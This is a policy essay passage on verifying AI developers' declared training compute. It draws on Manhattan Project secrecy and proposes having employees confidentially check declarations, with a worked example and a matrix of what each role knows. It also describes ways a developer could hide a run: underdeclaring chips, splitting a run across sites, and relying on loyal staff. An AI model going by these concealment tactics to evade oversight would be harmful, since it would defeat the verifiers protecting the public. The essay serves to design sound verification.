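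These chips can also do work unrelated to AI. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing a claim with the organisation's interests. Their example is a big AI company that claims to have used $1 billion of compute on weather simulations. If the claim is plausible, the company could move the simulations to ordinary processors, or the verifier could try to identify them from the code or from how data moves between chips. If the work isn't sensitive, the company can let the verifier look at it.

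### What workers on the Manhattan Project knew

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the best-known case of an employer hiding the purpose of the work from most of a large workforce. Wellerstein (2013), *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, gives a peak of 125,310 employees in mid-1944. Turnover was high, and he estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on the project by August 1945. *Loose Talk* (Shapin, 2021), a review of Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, reports Wellerstein's guess that perhaps 1 per cent of employees knew before Hiroshima that the goal was an atomic weapon. That would be about 1,250 people at the peak.

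PBS's *What Was the Manhattan Project?* cites an even lower estimate from *Life* magazine in 1945, that perhaps a thousand people knew the work involved atoms and no more than a few dozen knew its full meaning. The few dozen can be right only if "full meaning" is defined strictly, because the physicists at Los Alamos discussed the bomb's design among themselves from the beginning.

At the plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, by contrast, young women operated calutrons, machines that separated the uranium needed for a bomb from the more common kind. The National Park Service's *The Calutron Girls* gives their number as about 10,000, while Moore, in a post of the same title for the US National Archives, says a few thousand. Moore writes that an operator sat at a panel for eight hours and turned knobs to keep a needle within a narrow range. Her employers told her only that she was helping to win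 the war. The operators nevertheless produced more enriched uranium than the scientists with doctorates who competed against them. According to the Department of Energy, some operators noticed that colleagues who asked too many questions soon lost their jobs.

Managers knew more, but not enough to keep the plant safe. In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalls that senior people at Oak Ridge knew they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked or how powerful it would be. The Army thought the plant was safe because it would never hold enough purified uranium for a bomb. It didn't know that a far smaller amount could start a dangerous reaction in water. A visiting physicist discovered the problem when he saw workers wheeling a large bottle of uranium solution through the plant and learned that they meant to handle the purified material the same way.

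An officer wanted Feynman to give the plant's staff safety rules without the physics behind them. Feynman refused, saying nobody could follow the rules without understanding them, and a colonel agreed after thinking for five minutes. The engineers then learned to do the calculations themselves and began to redesign the plant.

Feynman also took over a group of young soldiers at Los Alamos who ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers meant. They had finished three problems in nine months. After he got permission to tell them about the bomb, they finished nine in three months. The explanation wasn't the only reason for the speedup, since the group also got a new supervisor and began to run several problems at once. Both stories are Feynman's own recollections, and he may have embellished them. Still, they are consistent with the calutron operators' success.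 Ignorance did little harm when the job was to keep a needle in the middle, but a lot when people had to find errors or invent better methods.

The Army had also wanted to compartmentalize the leading scientists' work. Shapin recounts that Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, persuaded the Army that progress required scientists to talk across specialities, and set up regular meetings where division leaders shared their problems. Even so, physicists on the project first learned about much of their colleagues' work from the official account published after Hiroshima.

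The project's security staff handled over 1,500 leaks of information to unauthorised people, about 100 suspected cases of espionage and about 200 of sabotage, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Most of the leaks seem to have been careless talk. Investigators who looked into why clergymen in the South were preaching about uranium 235 traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college. In March 1944 the *Cleveland Press* ran a story about a "Forbidden City" that its reporter had pieced together from rumours in Santa Fe, as Wellerstein told the radio station WQXR. The most damaging disclosures came from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist close to the centre of the work, who passed design information to the Soviet Union. The project had hidden its purpose from almost everyone at Oak Ridge, but Fuchs had to know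 the design because he was working on it.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The calutron operators at Oak Ridge had never seen a calutron before, and few people outside physics had heard that an atomic bomb was possible. An engineer on a training run has usually worked on other runs. They recognise the software, the loss curve and the regular checkpoints, and everybody in the field knows what developers use such large clusters for. Data centre electricians and technicians are in roughly the same position as the calutron operators, but most people on a contributor list are closer to the physicists.

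The jobs also differ. Software already does much of the routine monitoring of a cluster. The work left to people, such as tracing a numerical error to one server, is more like the work the soldiers did badly when they didn't know its purpose.

Isolating people would also be harder. In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, the policy researcher Dean Ball predicts that engineers who had to live in rural North Dakota would join a start-up instead. Sella Nevo, lead author of an earlier RAND report on protecting AI models, says in the same article that the strictest rules need to cover only small groups, since most lab work doesn't require direct access to the full model's parameters. But people without that access can still know what their colleagues are building.

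People who know what a run is for won't necessarily reveal it. The soldiers at Los Alamos worked harder once they knew about the bomb, and began working nights without supervision. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the project's official history attributed its secrecy largely to patriotism and loyalty to the men who were fighting. A government hiding a training run could appeal to the same feelings.

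### Comparing a declaration with what staff know

An employee can be a useful witness without recognising that anything is wrong. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier let employees confidentially read the parts of a declaration about their own work and report any mismatch. Alternatively, employees could supply facts that should match the declaration. In both cases, the verifier decides what a mismatch means.

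In the simplest version, the developer puts selected claims on a personal computer, such as its training code and how it divides compute among projects. An employee reads them while one representative of the developer and one of the verifier supervise. Neither supervisor can see the screen or the keyboard, so the developer can't watch what the employee is reading and the verifier learns no trade secrets. The verifier may also take a digest of the files to check that they match the claims the developer has made elsewhere. Otherwise the developer could show its staff an accurate declaration and send the verifier a false one.

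The meetings would take place in a building the verifier controls, possibly near the developer's offices. The developer would have to send relevant employees there regularly, and all visits would be the same length, so that nobody stood out by staying to talk. To make sure the right people came, the verifier could look up their publications, test whether they had the knowledge their job requires, and compare the number of people sent with what is normal for the role. If the developer sent impostors, any of them could report the deception.

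Suppose a developer trains a model like Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s for ten weeks but declares only 4,096 of them. At 40 per cent utilisation, the run uses 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while the declared cluster would have performed 9.8 × 10²⁴, just below a limit of 10²⁵. The table compares what the declaration implies with what employees would know, assuming Meta's layout, 16.8 million tokens per step and Llama 3's failure rate.

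| Employee | If the declaration were true | What the employee has seen |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling engineer | 512 servers on the job | 2,048 servers |
| Engineer who tuned the layout | 8 × 1 × 16 × 32 = 4,096 chips | 8 × 1 × 16 × 128 = 16,384 chips |
| Engineer on watch | About 25 seconds per step | About 6 seconds per step |
| Technician who replaces parts | A stop about every 12 hours | A stop about every 3 hours |
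| Electrician | 2.9 megawatts for the chips | 11.5 megawatts |
| Tester who sends prompts | Nothing to compare | The model's answers |

None of these people has to know the legal limit, the total compute or what the model is for. The engineer on watch doesn't even need to know the number of chips, because 4,096 of them would have to run at 160 per cent of their peak speed to finish a step in six seconds, which is impossible.

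A cleverer developer would declare all 16,384 chips but claim that 12,288 of them were serving customers. The electrician would then find nothing wrong, but the scheduling engineer still would. The check therefore works best if the declaration lists the chips, start date and layout of each job, because nearly all of these employees could then check some part of it. If it gave only a total in FLOP, most of them would have nothing to compare it with.

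Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might divide the work so well, and have such loyal staff, that every accomplice would lie. Splitting the run across sites would reduce the number of people who had to lie. If the developer trained the model at four sites with 4,096 chips each and declared four unrelated runs, a scheduling engineer at each site could honestly confirm the local figure. Only the people who coordinated the sites, and perhaps network engineers who noticed the traffic between them, could contradict the claim that the runs were unrelated. Rewards might tempt some of them to speak. To discourage false allegations, Baker and colleagues suggest paying only for those the verifier can confirm independently. It is unclear whether rewards would work if the developer tried hard to keep the group small and loyal. Even so, under the procedure, someone who might have been willing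 to keep quiet has to lie to an inspector.

### Scale and purpose by role

The matrix below shows which roles could be kept from knowing the run's total scale and which would also understand its purpose, assuming ordinary working practice with no special effort at concealment. Entries marked D rest mainly on published documents, and those marked I rest mainly on inference from what the job requires. Nearly every entry about purpose is an inference, because developers publish almost nothing about what they tell their staff.

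| Role | Scale observed | Scale derivable | Purpose understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training lead | Planned and actual total (D) | Any missing figure (D) | Training, type of model and project; a false declaration only if involved (I) |
| Engineer on watch | Progress and speed (D) | Total so far, often the planned total (D) | Training, usually the type of model (I) |
| Engineer who tunes and launches the job | Chips and tokens per step (D) | Parameters; the planned total if the step count is visible (D) | Training and that it is a language model (I) |
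| Scaling-law researcher who checks forecasts | The run's loss and compute (D) | Total (D) | Training, type of model and usually the project (I) |
| Scaling-law researcher who only fits curves | Small runs (D) | Order of magnitude of the large run (I) | That a larger run is likely, and the type of model (I) |
| Data engineers | Tokens prepared (D) | Total, if they also know the model's size (I) | Best view of whether the model is general-purpose (I) |
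| Reliability and scheduling engineers | Chips and hours per job (D) | Rough total (D) | Training, and a project name or code name (I) |
| Storage engineers | Size and timing of checkpoints (D) | Parameters; a rough total from servers and duration (D) | Training, little else (I) |
| Electricians | Power load (I) | Number of chips, but not the size of a run (I) | Little (I) |
| Engineers who serve models or generate samples | Chips and tokens generated (I) | Compute used for generation (I) | That their own load isn't training; perhaps where the text goes (I) |
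| Engineer who hosts the model for evaluation | Total and active parameters (D) | Training compute only with a token count (D) | What the model can do (I) |
| Testers who send prompts | None (I) | Nothing reliable (D) | Whether the model is general-purpose, but not which run produced it (I) |
| Embedded outside evaluators | Depends on their agreement (D) | Probably the total, where access is broad (I) | Type of model and the risks under review (D) |
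| Executives and compliance staff | Declared total, and the true one if they approve it (I) | Little without technical help (I) | Project; the violation if they order it (D) |
| Specialists who defeat technical checks | Perhaps the part they disguise (I) | Varies with the method (I) | That someone is hiding a violation (D) |
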